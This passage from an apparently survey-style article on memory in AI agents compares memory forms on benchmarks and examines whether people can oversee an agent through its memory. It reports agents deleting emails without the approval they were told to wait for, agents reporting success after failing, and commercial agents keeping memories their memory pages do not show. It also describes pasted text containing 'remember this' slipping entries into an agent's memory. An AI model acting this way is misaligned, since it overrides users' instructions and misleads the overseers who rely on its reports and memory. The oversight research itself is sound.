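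Retention and compliance don't measure what else ends up on the list. A model that copied every remark would score perfectly on retention and perhaps well on compliance. Instructions also expire, but as Wang and colleagues describe it, the small model adds entries and skips duplicates and has no step for removing entries. If Yue had approved the deletions after reading the suggestions, the instruction not to act would still have been on her agent's list. A usable version would need a way to mark an instruction as withdrawn, much as Zep gives outdated facts an end date.

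Another option is never to compact the user's messages. Agents that use observation masking already keep the original request word for word, so they can't lose its rules in this way. In the tool-use scenario, each history contained nine user messages on average, which would be simple to keep unless people had pasted long documents into them. A short list is more attractive for the chats, which had 257.

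### Saving the history, and blocking the action

Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and included its location in each summary, so in principle nothing was lost. Scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to 0.24. The drop could be due to chance, since there were so few runs, or to the time and context spent rereading old material. Fan and colleagues had also found that agents rarely used a tool for recalling removed text.

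An agent that has lost the instruction not to delete anything has no reason to search for it. The saved history would help only if the program made the agent search it before risky actions, which Salle and colleagues didn't test. People can still use the saved history to find out afterwards what the agent had been told.

None of these remedies guarantees that the agent will obey. In the inbox experiment, agents deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions right after the user had repeated the instruction. Anthropic's advice to block forbidden actions with a program therefore applies here. Rombaut found such controls in several coding agents. Gemini CLI checks each tool call against rules that allow it, forbid it or require the user's confirmation, and OpenCode can ask the user whether to allow a call once, allow it always or reject it. If the delete command had required confirmation,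 Yue's agent would have had to wait for her even after forgetting her instruction. But someone has to set the rule in advance, and it works only for actions that a program can recognize. A program can hold an email until the user approves it, but it can't easily tell whether the agent cited a primary source when a secondary one was easier to find.

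## Which form of memory answers later questions better

A separate list preserves users' standing instructions far better than summaries do, but people also ask agents about facts, events and reasons. Several teams have compared forms of memory on such questions by running the same model on the same histories and changing what it stores, and their rankings disagree. Original passages usually do best when the answer lies in one or two remarks, and organized memory does best when the answer depends on many observations. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how the tests were designed.

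### An early comparison of five forms

In *On the Structural Memory of LLM Agents*, Zeng, Fang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini answer questions from chunks (passages of up to 1,000 tokens), triples, summaries, or atomic facts (short sentences that each state one thing). A fifth memory combined all four. The table shows the results with one search per question. HotPotQA requires facts from several articles, NarrativeQA is about stories, and LoCoMo is about long conversations between two people. These three are scored by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. QuALITY is a multiple-choice reading test, scored by the percentage correct.

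| Memory | HotPotQA | NarrativeQA | LoCoMo | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 75.8 | 25.0 | 41.8 | 81.5 |
| Chunks | 76.9 | 29.8 | 40.6 | 76.0 |
| Triples | 74.1 | 22.0 | 41.1 | 61.5 |
| Atomic facts | 77.2 | 27.5 | 42.9 | 71.5 |
| Summaries | 74.8 | 32.9 | 44.9 | 76.0 |
| All four combined | 77.1 | 29.9 | 44.7 | 78.0 |

Triples did badly on stories and reading comprehension, probably because those questions often depend on motives and circumstances that don't fit into a subject, relation and object. On HotPotQA, where the questions are about connections between named things, all the forms scored within about three points of one another. With about 200 questions per test, gaps that small could be due to chance.

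The ranking also depended on the search method. When the model rewrote its query over several rounds before the final search, the score for chunks rose to 45.1 on LoCoMo, overtaking summaries, which fell to 43.9. The score for the combined memory rose to 82.1 on HotPotQA, the best score there.

Newer models have made these tests less demanding. A LoCoMo conversation averages about 24,000 tokens, less than 3% of what GPT-6 Astra accepts as input, so a current agent could read all of it. Memory matters most for histories too long to fit in the input, and results on short histories may not apply to them.

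### Three ways of writing and three of searching

*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) separated the effect of what an agent stores from the effect of how it searches. The experiments used GPT-5-mini as the model and 1,540 questions on ten LoCoMo conversations of about 600 turns each.

The researchers stored each conversation in three ways. The first kept the original text in chunks of three turns, with names and times. The second followed Mem0, in which a model extracts facts from each session and decides whether each fact is new, replaces an old one or repeats one. The third summarized each session in one paragraph.

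They then searched each store in three ways, always giving the model five entries. The first method searched by similarity of meaning, and the second used BM25, a standard method that looks for shared words. The third, a hybrid, took the ten best entries from each of the other two and had GPT-5.2 choose five of them. A model judged whether the answers were correct.

| Stored form | Similarity | Keywords (BM25) | Hybrid | Average |
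|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chunks | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% | 72.7% |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% | 66.3% |
| Session summaries | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% | 68.7% |
| Average | 73.4% | 57.1% | 77.2% | |

Average accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% across search methods, but only from 66.3% to 72.7% across stored forms. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the search method matters most, and that storing the original text, which needs no model calls, matches or beats the forms that do need them. The exception was keyword search, where summaries did best. They suggest this is because each summary entry contains more of the relevant words.

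The paper understates how much the stored form matters. It reports a spread of 3 to 8 points between forms, but its table shows 8 to 13, depending on the search method. Most of the apparent effect of the search method comes from including BM25, which did badly with every form. Moving from similarity search to the hybrid method gained 3 to 5 points, while original chunks beat summaries by 7.8 points under both methods. A developer who already uses similarity search would therefore gain more by replacing summaries with original chunks than by adding the hybrid step, which also requires a model call per question.

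The analysis of wrong answers doesn't settle the matter either. Yuan and colleagues attribute most errors to retrieval, which failed on 11% to 46% of all questions, while the model misused relevant entries on only 4% to 8%. But they also count it as a retrieval failure when the stored text had already lost the answer. With hybrid search, retrieval failures rose from 11.4% with original chunks to 15.1% with facts and 18.2% with summaries. Some of that increase may well come from information that the model dropped while writing the facts and summaries.

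### Rewriting what users said

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested twelve memory systems in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, then changed individual parts of some of them. (A different Zhou's team compared plain search with six memory systems.) Two of the researchers work for MemTensor, which makes MemOS, one of the twelve systems tested.

Their most direct comparison of forms used LightMem, a system designed to keep costs low. It stored only what users said, in one of three forms: word for word, with filler words removed, or as one summary per session. On LongMemEval, the score is the percentage of answers that contain the exact reference answer.

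| Stored text | LoCoMo (F1) | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Word for word | 38.9 | 26.0% |
| Filler removed | 38.6 | 10.7% |
| Session summaries | 15.6 | 11.7% |

Removing filler made almost no difference on LoCoMo but more than halved the score on LongMemEval. The LongMemEval measure is strict about wording, so some of the lost points may come from correct answers that were phrased differently. Phrasing is less likely to explain the drop in F1 from 38.9 to 15.6 with summaries, because F1 gives partial credit.

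In the main comparison, no system did best on every test. Zep's graph had the highest accuracy on LongMemEval, at 48.0% according to a model judge, while MemOS, which combines text with structured details, most often matched the exact reference answer on LoCoMo. MemoChat, which keeps topics, summaries and the original turns together, completed the most tasks in a set of database tasks, at 55.4%.

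Graph memory looked strongest on questions about facts that had changed. Zep's answers to these questions contained the correct phrase 44.4% of the time, compared with 20.0% for both a model with the full history and plain similarity search. The gap is large, but the percentages fit a small sample of 45 questions, which would mean 20 correct answers for Zep and 9 for each of the others.

### Adding a graph to the same system

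Plain Mem0 and its graph version, Mem0ᵍ, share much of their software, and at least three teams other than the developer have compared them. Wu and colleagues tested both on LongMemEval with two sizes of the model Qwen3.5 and scored the answers by F1.

| Questions about | Plain, 9B model | Graph, 9B | Plain, 27B model | Graph, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user said | 56.5 | 55.6 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
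| What the assistant said | 47.8 | 22.9 | 50.1 | 41.9 |
| Several sessions combined | 25.5 | 30.7 | 33.0 | 38.5 |
| Dates and order of events | 29.7 | 35.5 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| Facts that changed | 36.7 | 40.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |
| All questions | 34.2 | 35.0 | 42.2 | 43.4 |

The overall scores are almost equal because the graph's gains and losses cancel out. It helped with questions that combine sessions, involve dates or concern changed facts, but hurt on questions about a particular statement. On questions about the assistant's statements, the graph scored 25 points lower with the smaller model and 8 points lower with the larger one, perhaps because a stronger model extracts better triples. On LoCoMo, the plain version led by 62.9% to 58.6% with the smaller model, but the two were nearly tied with the larger one, at 71.6% and 71.0%.

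Zhou and colleagues also found little difference between the two versions, with F1 scores of 6.2 for plain and 6.5 for graph on LoCoMo. These scores are far below the 34.6 and 41.7 that Wu and colleagues measured for plain Mem0 on the same benchmark. Different models and settings could account for some of this, but a sixfold gap suggests that the installation or the prompts also differed in an important way. When scores for the same software vary this much, a difference of a few points between two systems is weak evidence about their forms of memory.

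Wu and colleagues also built their own system, which groups related memories in a tree, and then replaced the tree with a graph made by Zep's method. F1 on LoCoMo fell from 43.4 to 40.6. It fell about four points on questions about single facts and three on questions that combine facts, and it did not fall on questions about time. The researchers were testing their own design, but the experiment is useful because they changed only how the memories were organized.

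### Questions that need a ledger or a family tree

Most questions in LoCoMo and LongMemEval depend on a few remarks, which favors search. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (Shutova, Olenina and colleagues, 2026) introduces tests that people would solve by keeping organized notes. The agent reads a series of messages and must work out who is related to whom, who currently lives near the user, how a group should settle its shared expenses, or what kinds of films the user prefers. The main set, StructMemEval, has 51 scenarios of at least 250 messages each.

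The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Plain search gives the model the ten most relevant messages. EMem breaks the history into short statements and searches those. Mem-agent keeps notes in ordinary text files, which the model can create and edit freely.

| Memory | Changing situations | Family and company trees | Shared expenses | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
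| Plain search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| EMem | 29 | 57 | 0 | 14 |
| Mem0 | 29 | 72 | 0 | 18 |
| Mem0ᵍ | 0 | 72 | 0 | 17 |
| Mem-agent | 84 | 98 | 16 | 37 |

Organized memory should help most on these tasks, but the system that did best stores its memory in text files. Mem0's graph version did no better than its plain version even on family trees, which seem well suited to a graph. The model needs some way to keep related facts together, but this doesn't require a database.

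The advantage also appears only in longer scenarios. In shorter ones, plain search did better than both Mem0 and Mem-agent, but it fell behind once the relevant messages no longer all fit in the search results. The main results don't include a model with the entire history in its prompt, or one that can run code over the log. A few hundred short messages would easily fit in a current context window, so it isn't clear that such a model would need organized notes.

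Shutova and colleagues also found that agents sometimes organize their memory without being told to, but not reliably. In one scenario, a user in Bali has two neighbors, Franz and Elif, and then moves to Montreal, where Marie lives next door. An agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash kept a file for each person and marked all three as neighbors. After the move, it updated only the user's address, so it still counted all three as neighbors. When the researchers advised it to group neighbors by place, it only needed to update the address. In family trees, the same agent might record that A is B's mother but not that B is A's daughter, and then fail to find the link from the other direction.

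Such hints raised accuracy considerably, which suggests that models can often organize information but fail to recognize when a task calls for it. However, a hint also reveals what kind of question to expect. A designer choosing columns for a table has the same advantage, but an agent in ordinary use may not.

Shared expenses stayed difficult even with hints. The agents' arithmetic was usually fine, but they skipped payments, invented them or recorded them twice. One agent listed the same €18 round of drinks under two descriptions, and another recorded a €15 sandwich that nobody had mentioned. Rare mistakes add up in a long ledger. If an agent has a 99% chance of recording each payment correctly, independently of the others, it has only a $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ chance of recording 100 payments without a mistake.

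The choice of model mattered as much as the memory software. With Mem-agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 59% across the four kinds of task, Claude Sonnet 5 50%, GPT-5.5 35% and Claude Opus 4.7 27%. Opus scored 30% on the tree scenarios, while the older Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 98%. The set has ten of these scenarios, and the researchers ran several of these models only once, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, a newer or generally stronger model doesn't necessarily keep better notes.

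### A running balance and the reason for a decision

An invented account shows why the two kinds of question favor different memories. The agent from the invoicing example also keeps track of what a client owes:

| Date | Event | Change | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Invoice | +$1,200 | $1,200 |
| 9 March | Payment | −$500 | $700 |
| 16 March | Credit for the due-date bug | −$150 | $550 |
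| 23 March | Invoice | +$800 | $1,350 |
| 30 March | Payment | −$1,000 | $350 |

If someone asks what the client owes, the ledger gives $350 at once. If the agent instead searches its messages for invoices and payments and misses the one about the credit, it gets $500, and nothing in the four messages it found shows that one is missing. With hundreds of transactions, five or ten search results are too few to work out the balance.

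The credit came from a message in which the developer wrote, "Take $150 off. The due-date bug got them a late-fee notice, and their renewal is next week. Don't offer this to anyone else." In April, a second client complains about the same bug, and a colleague asks the agent whether to give a credit. The ledger gives the bug as the reason for the first credit, which suggests the second client should get one too, but the developer's message rules that out. A search for "credit" and "due-date bug" would probably find the message, because the whole answer is in one place.

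The difference comes from how much of the past each question needs. Every new balance is the old balance plus the latest change,

$$b_t = b_{t-1} + x_t,$$

so one number can stand in for all earlier transactions and is sufficient for calculating any later balance. Reasons have no such substitute. Nobody knew in March that the most useful part of the message would be its last sentence.

The single number can also go wrong. If the agent fails to record one payment, every later balance is wrong. If each row links to its message, the agent can check the total against the source. It could also keep only the messages and add up the amounts with code whenever someone asks. That would work for "$500 received" but not for "they've paid half of it", which a model would have to interpret.

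### Why the rankings conflict

Which form of memory works best depends a good deal on the type of question, much as it depended on the type of task in AriGraph's games. But results conflict even on the same benchmark. Zeng and colleagues found that summaries did best and chunks worst with a single similarity search on LoCoMo, while Yuan and colleagues found the reverse.

Chunk size may explain this. Three turns of a LoCoMo conversation come to roughly 120 tokens, whereas chunks in the earlier study could be up to 1,000 tokens long and would often have included a lot of irrelevant talk. The later study also used a newer model, which may be better at interpreting raw conversation. The scoring method can't be the explanation, since chunks also came first on F1 in the later study.

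Tests also tend to fix the number of entries the model receives rather than the amount of text. Five summaries of whole sessions cover far more of a conversation than five chunks, which contain only 15 of about 600 turns. MemAudit had the same problem because it ranked systems using five retrieved entries. Wu and colleagues found that scores on LoCoMo rose substantially as the number of entries increased from one to ten, so a system can fall behind because its entries are short.

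F1 can also mislead, because it scores an answer by the words it shares with the reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Kolkata time". The wrong answer "Tokyo time" shares one of its two words with the reference and scores 0.5. The correct answer "It fails whenever someone uses Kolkata" scores 0.25, because five of its six words don't match. With hybrid search, Yuan and colleagues measured an average F1 of 0.22, while the judge accepted 77% of the answers. A system that answers briefly can therefore get a higher F1 than one that is right more often.

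The length of the conversation history also affects how well each form of memory works, and many benchmarks are too short to show this. When Zhou and colleagues sorted LoCoMo questions by how many sessions lay between the evidence and the end of the conversation, the F1 of plain similarity search fell from 37.1 for recent evidence to 7.4 for the oldest. Systems with graphs or layered summaries declined much less. Plain search might therefore do very well on a short history and poorly on one that covers a year, although a better search model might also reduce the decline.

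Some rankings would change if they included time. Zhou and colleagues combined several accuracy measures into a score from 0 to 100 and added up the time for building and searching the memory. Zep scored above 84 but took 155 seconds per question. MemoryOS, which moves memories between short-term and long-term storage, scored 82 in 29 seconds, and LightMem scored 48 in under 4 seconds.

A memory that is good for answering questions may not help an agent act. With the larger Qwen model, MemoryOS scored highest on LongMemEval among the existing systems that Wu and colleagues tested. On MemoryArena, where agents carry out connected tasks over several sessions, MemoryOS completed an average of 6.5% of tasks, compared with 12.5% for Zep and 11.6% for the much simpler MemoryBank. None of the systems completed any shopping or travel-planning tasks, so these results mostly show that the benchmark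 is very hard for current agents.

### A comparison that would settle the dispute

A decisive test would need histories several times longer than the model's context window. The same model would write every form of memory and answer every question, and the testers would then repeat the experiment with a weaker and a stronger model. Each form would get the same number of tokens in the prompt and use the search method that worked best for it on a separate set of histories.

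Testers should compare original passages, summaries, records, and passages and records together. They should also include an agent that can run code over the complete log, because it might produce a balance or a family tree on demand without having maintained one. They should report results separately for questions about single remarks, reasons, changed facts and running totals, since an average can hide opposite results, as it did for Mem0's two versions.

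They would also need many histories, and not just many questions. LoCoMo's 1,540 questions come from ten conversations, and if a system misunderstands one conversation, it may get several questions wrong for the same reason. With 154 questions per conversation and a correlation of only 0.02 between results from the same conversation, the effective number of independent questions would be

$$\frac{1540}{1 + 153 \times 0.02} \approx 380.$$

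If passages and records together answered questions about totals and changed facts better than passages alone, and questions about reasons no worse, developers would have good reason to maintain both. If the agent with code did equally well from the log alone, records would mainly save time and money, and developers could create them when a question required them.

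## Whether readable memory lets people oversee an agent

An agent can answer questions well from its memory and still be hard to supervise. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect readable files to help people catch a dangerous plan before an agent carries it out. That depends on whether a person can read the memory, whether it is accurate and complete, whether the agent acts on it, and whether a person can correct it.

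A supervisor who relies on an agent's notes can be wrong about the agent in three ways, even when the notes are easy to read. Suppose a developer tells the invoicing agent not to touch the billing database or its backups, and the agent writes, "Don't touch the billing database." The note leaves out the backups. The agent may also ignore the note and run a clean-up script on the database. When the developer later lifts the ban and deletes the note, a weekly summary may still repeat the ban.

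### Entries that disappear without a trace

A reader can check what a summary contains against the log, but can't tell from the summary alone what its writer left out. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) found a severe case of this in their own software. Their companion agent, Lita, chatted with nine of their colleagues on Slack for about a month. It stored facts about each user, observations about their habits, and a first-person account of how it was changing.

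When Lita made an observation similar to an earlier one, the program should have merged the two and raised its confidence in the result. It checked for similarity by splitting each entry at the spaces and looking for three shared words. But the entries were in Japanese, which is written without spaces between words, so the program treated each entry as one word and never found a match.

| Memory | Entries written | Entries kept | Did merging work? |
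|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about users | 253 | 253 | Yes |
| Observations about habits | 402 | 106 | No |
| Account of its own changes | 184 | 50 | No |

When a list was full, the program discarded the entry with the lowest confidence, which was the oldest because confidence never rose. It kept 12 of 61 observations for the most talkative user and 10 of 15 for the quietest.

Users could list what Lita had stored about them, but the list did not show what it had lost. On a questionnaire, they rated its memory of past conversations, which did work, at 67% of the scale. They gave 50% to the statement that it understood their interests, although it had lost almost three quarters of its observations about their habits. They were more sceptical of its claim that it was changing through conversation, which only one of the nine accepted.

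Lita's developers also read the memory without finding the fault. Ikeda used a copy of Lita's full account of itself to prepare the questionnaire and checked the result against a newer copy. An audit exposed the fault four months later.

The study is small, and because the questionnaire was anonymous, nobody can compare a user's ratings with what Lita had kept about that user. The fault is also specific to one program. But any memory system can report how many entries it writes, merges and discards, and a report of "402 written, 0 merged, 106 kept" would have revealed this fault immediately.

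Counts can't show whether the discarded entries mattered, and people may not agree on whether they did. When two members of the team judged whether one entry in Lita's account of itself made another redundant, they agreed on 58 of 100 pairs, which is barely better than chance (kappa = 0.02).

### What commercial agents keep out of sight

Commercial agents may also remember things that their memory pages don't list. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested free accounts with five of these agents in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, such as a home address or an illness, and mentioned these attributes in ordinary conversations. They chose unusual values that an agent was unlikely to guess.

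The researchers then deleted the conversations but kept the agents' saved memories. They read the memory page, asked a general question such as "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each attribute separately. The table shows how many of the 83 attributes each method revealed.

| Agent | Memory page | General question | Specific questions | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
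| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |

Jarin and colleagues report a difference of about 20% between the memory page and specific questions. This makes the gap sound smaller than it is, because the figure is a share of all 83 attributes. On average, the memory page showed 17 attributes, while the three methods together found 41. Even for Claude, where the page and the specific questions revealed the same number of attributes, answers revealed five that were not on the page.

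The average depends heavily on Gemini and Copilot, whose pages showed none of the attributes. Some answers may also have come from conversations that the researchers had deleted but the company still stored, rather than from a hidden part of the memory. Either way, the agent can use information that the page doesn't show the user.

Asking an agent about its memory is a poor substitute for reading it. For every agent, a general question revealed fewer attributes than specific ones, so a supervisor who doesn't already know what to ask about will miss a lot.

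Agents also saved things that nobody had asked them to remember. In a second version of the test, the invented users pasted text that happened to contain phrases such as "remember this" and then asked for help with it. The average share of attributes that agents stored rose from 49% to 58%. A document from a stranger could add entries to an agent's memory in the same way.

### Files too long to read

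A complete and accurate memory can still be too long for anyone to read. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents. One of them opened Codex's memory list during the interview and found more than a thousand lines, many of them details of how the agent had carried out old tasks. Ten of the 12 typically looked at the memory only after something had gone wrong. In a later study, another developer had a memory file of more than 2,000 lines, which would take about 100 minutes to read at 12 words a line and 240 words a minute.

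Memory can also be too long for a model to read. In MemAudit, one system's entries exceeded the context window of the model that was supposed to read them.

A supervisor could read much less by skipping entries that have no effect on the agent. In *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) logged every time their system retrieved an entry while answering questions or updating its memory. On LoCoMo, the system never retrieved 74.6% of the entries, so they couldn't have influenced any answer. The log shows which entries the model has received so far, but not which ones the agent will need later, and the most important entry may be an instruction that hasn't been used yet.

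### Deleting an entry to see whether it matters

A model may ignore an entry even after receiving it. Jia and colleagues check this by deleting the entry and asking the same question again. If $R(\tau)$ is the score of a run $\tau$ and $R(\tau^{-e_i})$ is the score of the same run without entry $e_i$, the entry's contribution is

$$D_i = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{-e_i}).$$

The model answers a question and lists the memory entries it used. The program then removes one of those entries, searches the memory again and has the model answer the question again.

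| Answer with the entry | Answer without it | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The model needed the entry for this question |
| Right | Right | The entry was irrelevant, or the model could get the answer elsewhere |
| Wrong | Right | The entry misled the model |

Suppose the invoicing agent correctly answers that the test fails under Kolkata time. If someone deletes the note about Kolkata and the answer becomes "I don't know", the answer depended on the note. If the answer stays the same, the agent may have found the time zone in a table row that repeats it. In the researchers' system, answers often stayed the same after such deletions, partly because the system also keeps every message word for word.

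Duplicates make the test impractical with ordinary questions. More than half of the useful messages in LoCoMo support several questions, and when one entry is removed, similar entries make up for it. Jia and colleagues calculate that they would need about 340 repetitions to detect the average effect. They therefore wrote questions that only one message could answer. When they removed that message, the model got 98.7% of these questions wrong, so a single repetition was usually enough.

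They use the test to train a model that manages memory, but a supervisor could also use it to check an agent's account of what it used. In their calibration, the model's lists included every entry whose removal changed the answer, but only 65% of the listed entries had that effect. A list of sources can therefore be a good guide to where to look, but it doesn't prove that each source mattered.

To test whether a note affects an agent's actions, a supervisor would have to run the agent with and without the note in a copy of its working environment. For example, if a note forbids the agent from touching the billing database, but the agent leaves the database alone in both runs, the note may not be what protects it.

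### Altering an agent's past experience

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed what agents remembered instead of only deleting it. They tested four memory systems that help an agent learn from earlier tasks, using nine benchmarks in question answering, mathematics, household simulations and web browsing. All four systems store short lessons drawn from past attempts, and some also store complete records of successful ones.

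If an agent relies on a memory, changing that memory should affect what the agent does. To test this, the researchers emptied the complete records, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons, garbled important parts, replaced them with irrelevant advice, or filled the space with meaningless symbols.

On most tasks, agents did much worse when the researchers emptied the complete records or replaced them with unrelated ones. Changes to the lessons usually made little difference. This was also true of ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons, so the agent has no complete record to follow instead. Removing its lessons lowered the success rate, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols had almost no effect. The agent seemed to benefit from having a block of text, regardless of its content. Larger models did better overall but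 were no more sensitive to the lessons.

The result is a problem for anyone who hopes to predict an agent's behaviour from a short, readable file. The complete records had more influence, but they take much longer to read. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference partly to lessons too vague to guide an action. A note such as "The test fails only under Kolkata time" is much more specific, and their experiment doesn't show that an agent would ignore it. An agent can also reasonably disregard irrelevant advice, so unchanged behaviour isn't always a fault.

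Agents can also rely on their experience too much. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents that had used a tool successfully stopped checking its results. When the tool changed without notice, they failed but reported success. With incomplete documentation, they did worse than agents that had no experience. Making agents check the stored result solved the problem but required extra model calls. Labelling memories with version numbers didn't solve it. A supervisor who read such an agent's memory would find an accurate but outdated record.

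### Showing developers which memories an agent used

Zhang and colleagues built MemoSync to help developers see which memories affect a coding agent's work and correct them. Before the agent starts, MemoSync lists the memory entries the agent plans to use and why, and the developer can add or remove entries. The agent cites the entries it is following as it works, and the developer can stop it to correct a mistake. Afterwards, a separate model call reads the whole exchange and reports whether the agent followed each entry, violated it or did not need it.

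In one of the researchers' examples, a project has a rule that prices are stored in whole cents, but the agent charges a test order of $12.50 as 12.5 instead of 1250 and doesn't cite the rule. The check afterwards reports the violation and points to the line. The developer can then make the rule compulsory for the next run.

The researchers compared MemoSync with two simpler arrangements in a study of 132 people, 44 in each group. In one group, the agent managed its memory automatically and showed a summary of it. In another, people shared an ordinary text file with the agent. Everyone built two rental websites over four sessions with Claude Code running DeepSeek V4 Flash.

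| Measure | Automatic memory | Shared text file | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 47.7% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Participants' accuracy about what the agent remembered | 87.1% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
| Match between stored text and what participants wanted | 77.6% | 66.2% | 88.0% |
| Error in judging how far the agent applied an entry (5-point scale) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Times participants inspected memory | 7.3 | 8.7 | 70.3 |
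| Times participants changed memory | under 1 | under 1 | 25.3 |

People with the shared file could read and edit everything in it, yet they were the least accurate about what the agent remembered. Zhang and colleagues think participants lost track of the file as it grew. MemoSync's users checked far more without reporting a heavier workload, probably because the program showed them the relevant entries.

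The accuracy measure has a serious weakness, however. The questionnaire included only entries that the agent had stored in full, so the right answer was always the highest rating, and someone who trusted the agent completely would have scored 100%. An attention check caught people who rated entries without reading them, but no question covered anything the agent had failed to store. The result therefore shows that MemoSync's users were better at recognizing what was in memory, but it can't show whether they would have noticed that something was missing.

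The higher task score is also hard to attribute to oversight of memory. MemoSync's users were already ahead in the first session, before the agent had any earlier sessions to draw on. They also had live citations, a check of the finished work and help choosing entries, and the study didn't test these features separately.

In all three groups, agents carried out about 90% or more of what participants wanted them to remember. This result looks very different from those with altered lessons, perhaps because entries such as "store prices in whole cents" are specific. But the agents might have followed some of these rules anyway, and nobody repeated the runs without the entries.

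Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One came back after leaving the agent to work and found that the check had caught an ignored entry the developer would otherwise have missed. Six let the agent work for longer stretches as the week went on, perhaps because they had good reason to trust it or because they were growing careless. Several also wanted fewer requests for confirmation, so people may check less once the system is no longer new.

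### Deleted facts that survive in copies

When a person deletes an entry, the agent may still have the same information in a summary. In one test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 new memories from 2,795 conversation turns. If a user deletes one of those turns, the memories based on it remain. *Forget the Lineage* also reports that a version of Mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into its history table.

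In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how often facts copied into an agent's memory reveal a secret after the original is deleted. They hid a random code in a user's message, had a model store the main facts from each conversation, and then deleted the code from the message. Gemma 3 12B still revealed the code from the stored facts in 21% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini in 22%. These rates were no lower than without the deletion.

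The leaks stopped when the researchers also rewrote the affected summaries, removed the secret from them, or replaced the code with a marker. But with only 50 cases per model, a true leak rate of up to about 6% could have produced no leaks. The test also counted only exact copies of the code. Real secrets are harder to remove, because a summary can describe someone's illness without repeating a word of the original message.

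In the same study, summarizing made secrets less likely to leak. Gemma revealed 73% of the codes with the original messages and 29% when it stored only the main facts. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about the user fell by only five points. Losing detail makes summaries unreliable but can also protect privacy, though a supervisor can't count on it to remove a particular secret.

Many systems can't delete a memory when a user asks them to in conversation. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) reports that A-MEM can overwrite a note but not remove it, and that some other systems can do neither. In others, forgetting only makes an entry less likely to appear in search results. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that the right question can still retrieve it.

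Jarin and colleagues also deleted both the conversations and the saved memories in commercial agents, waited 48 hours and repeated their specific questions. The table shows how often an answer revealed the attribute after they deleted only the conversations and after they deleted both.

| Agent | Ordinary conversations | Pasted text with "remember" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% → 26.7% | 45.5% → 28.3% |
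| Gemini | 10.3% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 7.9% |
| Copilot | 24.8% → 23.8% | 33.3% → 1.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% → 0.6% | 19.4% → 5.0% |
| Replika | about 26% → 13.4% | about 21% → 17.8% |

Copilot's two results are so different that they probably don't reflect a stable property of the product. The researchers used only two invented people, so a failed deletion in one account could have a large effect on the results. ChatGPT's results are more consistent and suggest that its users couldn't rely on the delete button in the summer of 2026.

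A supervisor and a user may want different things from deletion. To investigate an accident, a supervisor needs to know what the agent believed at the time, even if someone has since corrected it. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that keeps every old version of an entry for auditing but leaves outdated ones out of ordinary searches. This suits a withdrawn instruction but not a medical detail that the user wants gone, so a memory system needs separate ways to retire an entry and to erase it.

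### Latent memory and encrypted summaries

Latent memory makes all of this harder, but it has real advantages for the agent. Consider a model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens that represents each position in a text by 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each. Choosing one token conveys at most

$$\log_2 200{,}000 \approx 17.6 \text{ bits},$$

while the numbers have room for $4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536$ bits. They can't add anything to the original text, and much of the room may go unused. But they can preserve details that a short summary would drop. The model also saves time because it doesn't have to write a summary or process the old text again. Storing such numbers also helped in the coding tests by Chai and colleagues.

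A supervisor who opens this memory sees only numbers. They can ask the model what the memory contains, but the commercial agents revealed much less when asked a general question than when asked specific ones. Researchers can also train a program to detect a particular fact in the numbers, but they must know which fact to look for.

Correction is difficult too. In a typical language model, the numbers for each sentence depend on the sentences before it, so if someone erases the numbers for a remark about an illness, those for later sentences may still carry traces of it. The safest approach would be to delete the remark from the text and recompute everything after it, which gives up some of the time saved.

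Keeping the original log alongside the latent memory would help, because a supervisor could then read everything the agent had seen, although the log would not show which parts the agent had retained.

An encrypted summary raises the same problem. In a sample response from OpenAI's compaction service, the user's message appears as plain text, followed by an encrypted item. According to earlier documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the service keeps all the user's messages word for word and replaces the agent's messages, tool calls and results with the encrypted item. OpenAI's current guide says only that the output can include some earlier items. If user messages are kept, instructions such as "don't touch the billing database" are less likely to be lost than in a summary that omits those messages. But a supervisor still can't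 check what the agent has carried forward about its own work.

UK AISI's Inspect lets outside testers use the model provider's own compaction. If they do this with an OpenAI model, they can't read the agent's compacted memory either.

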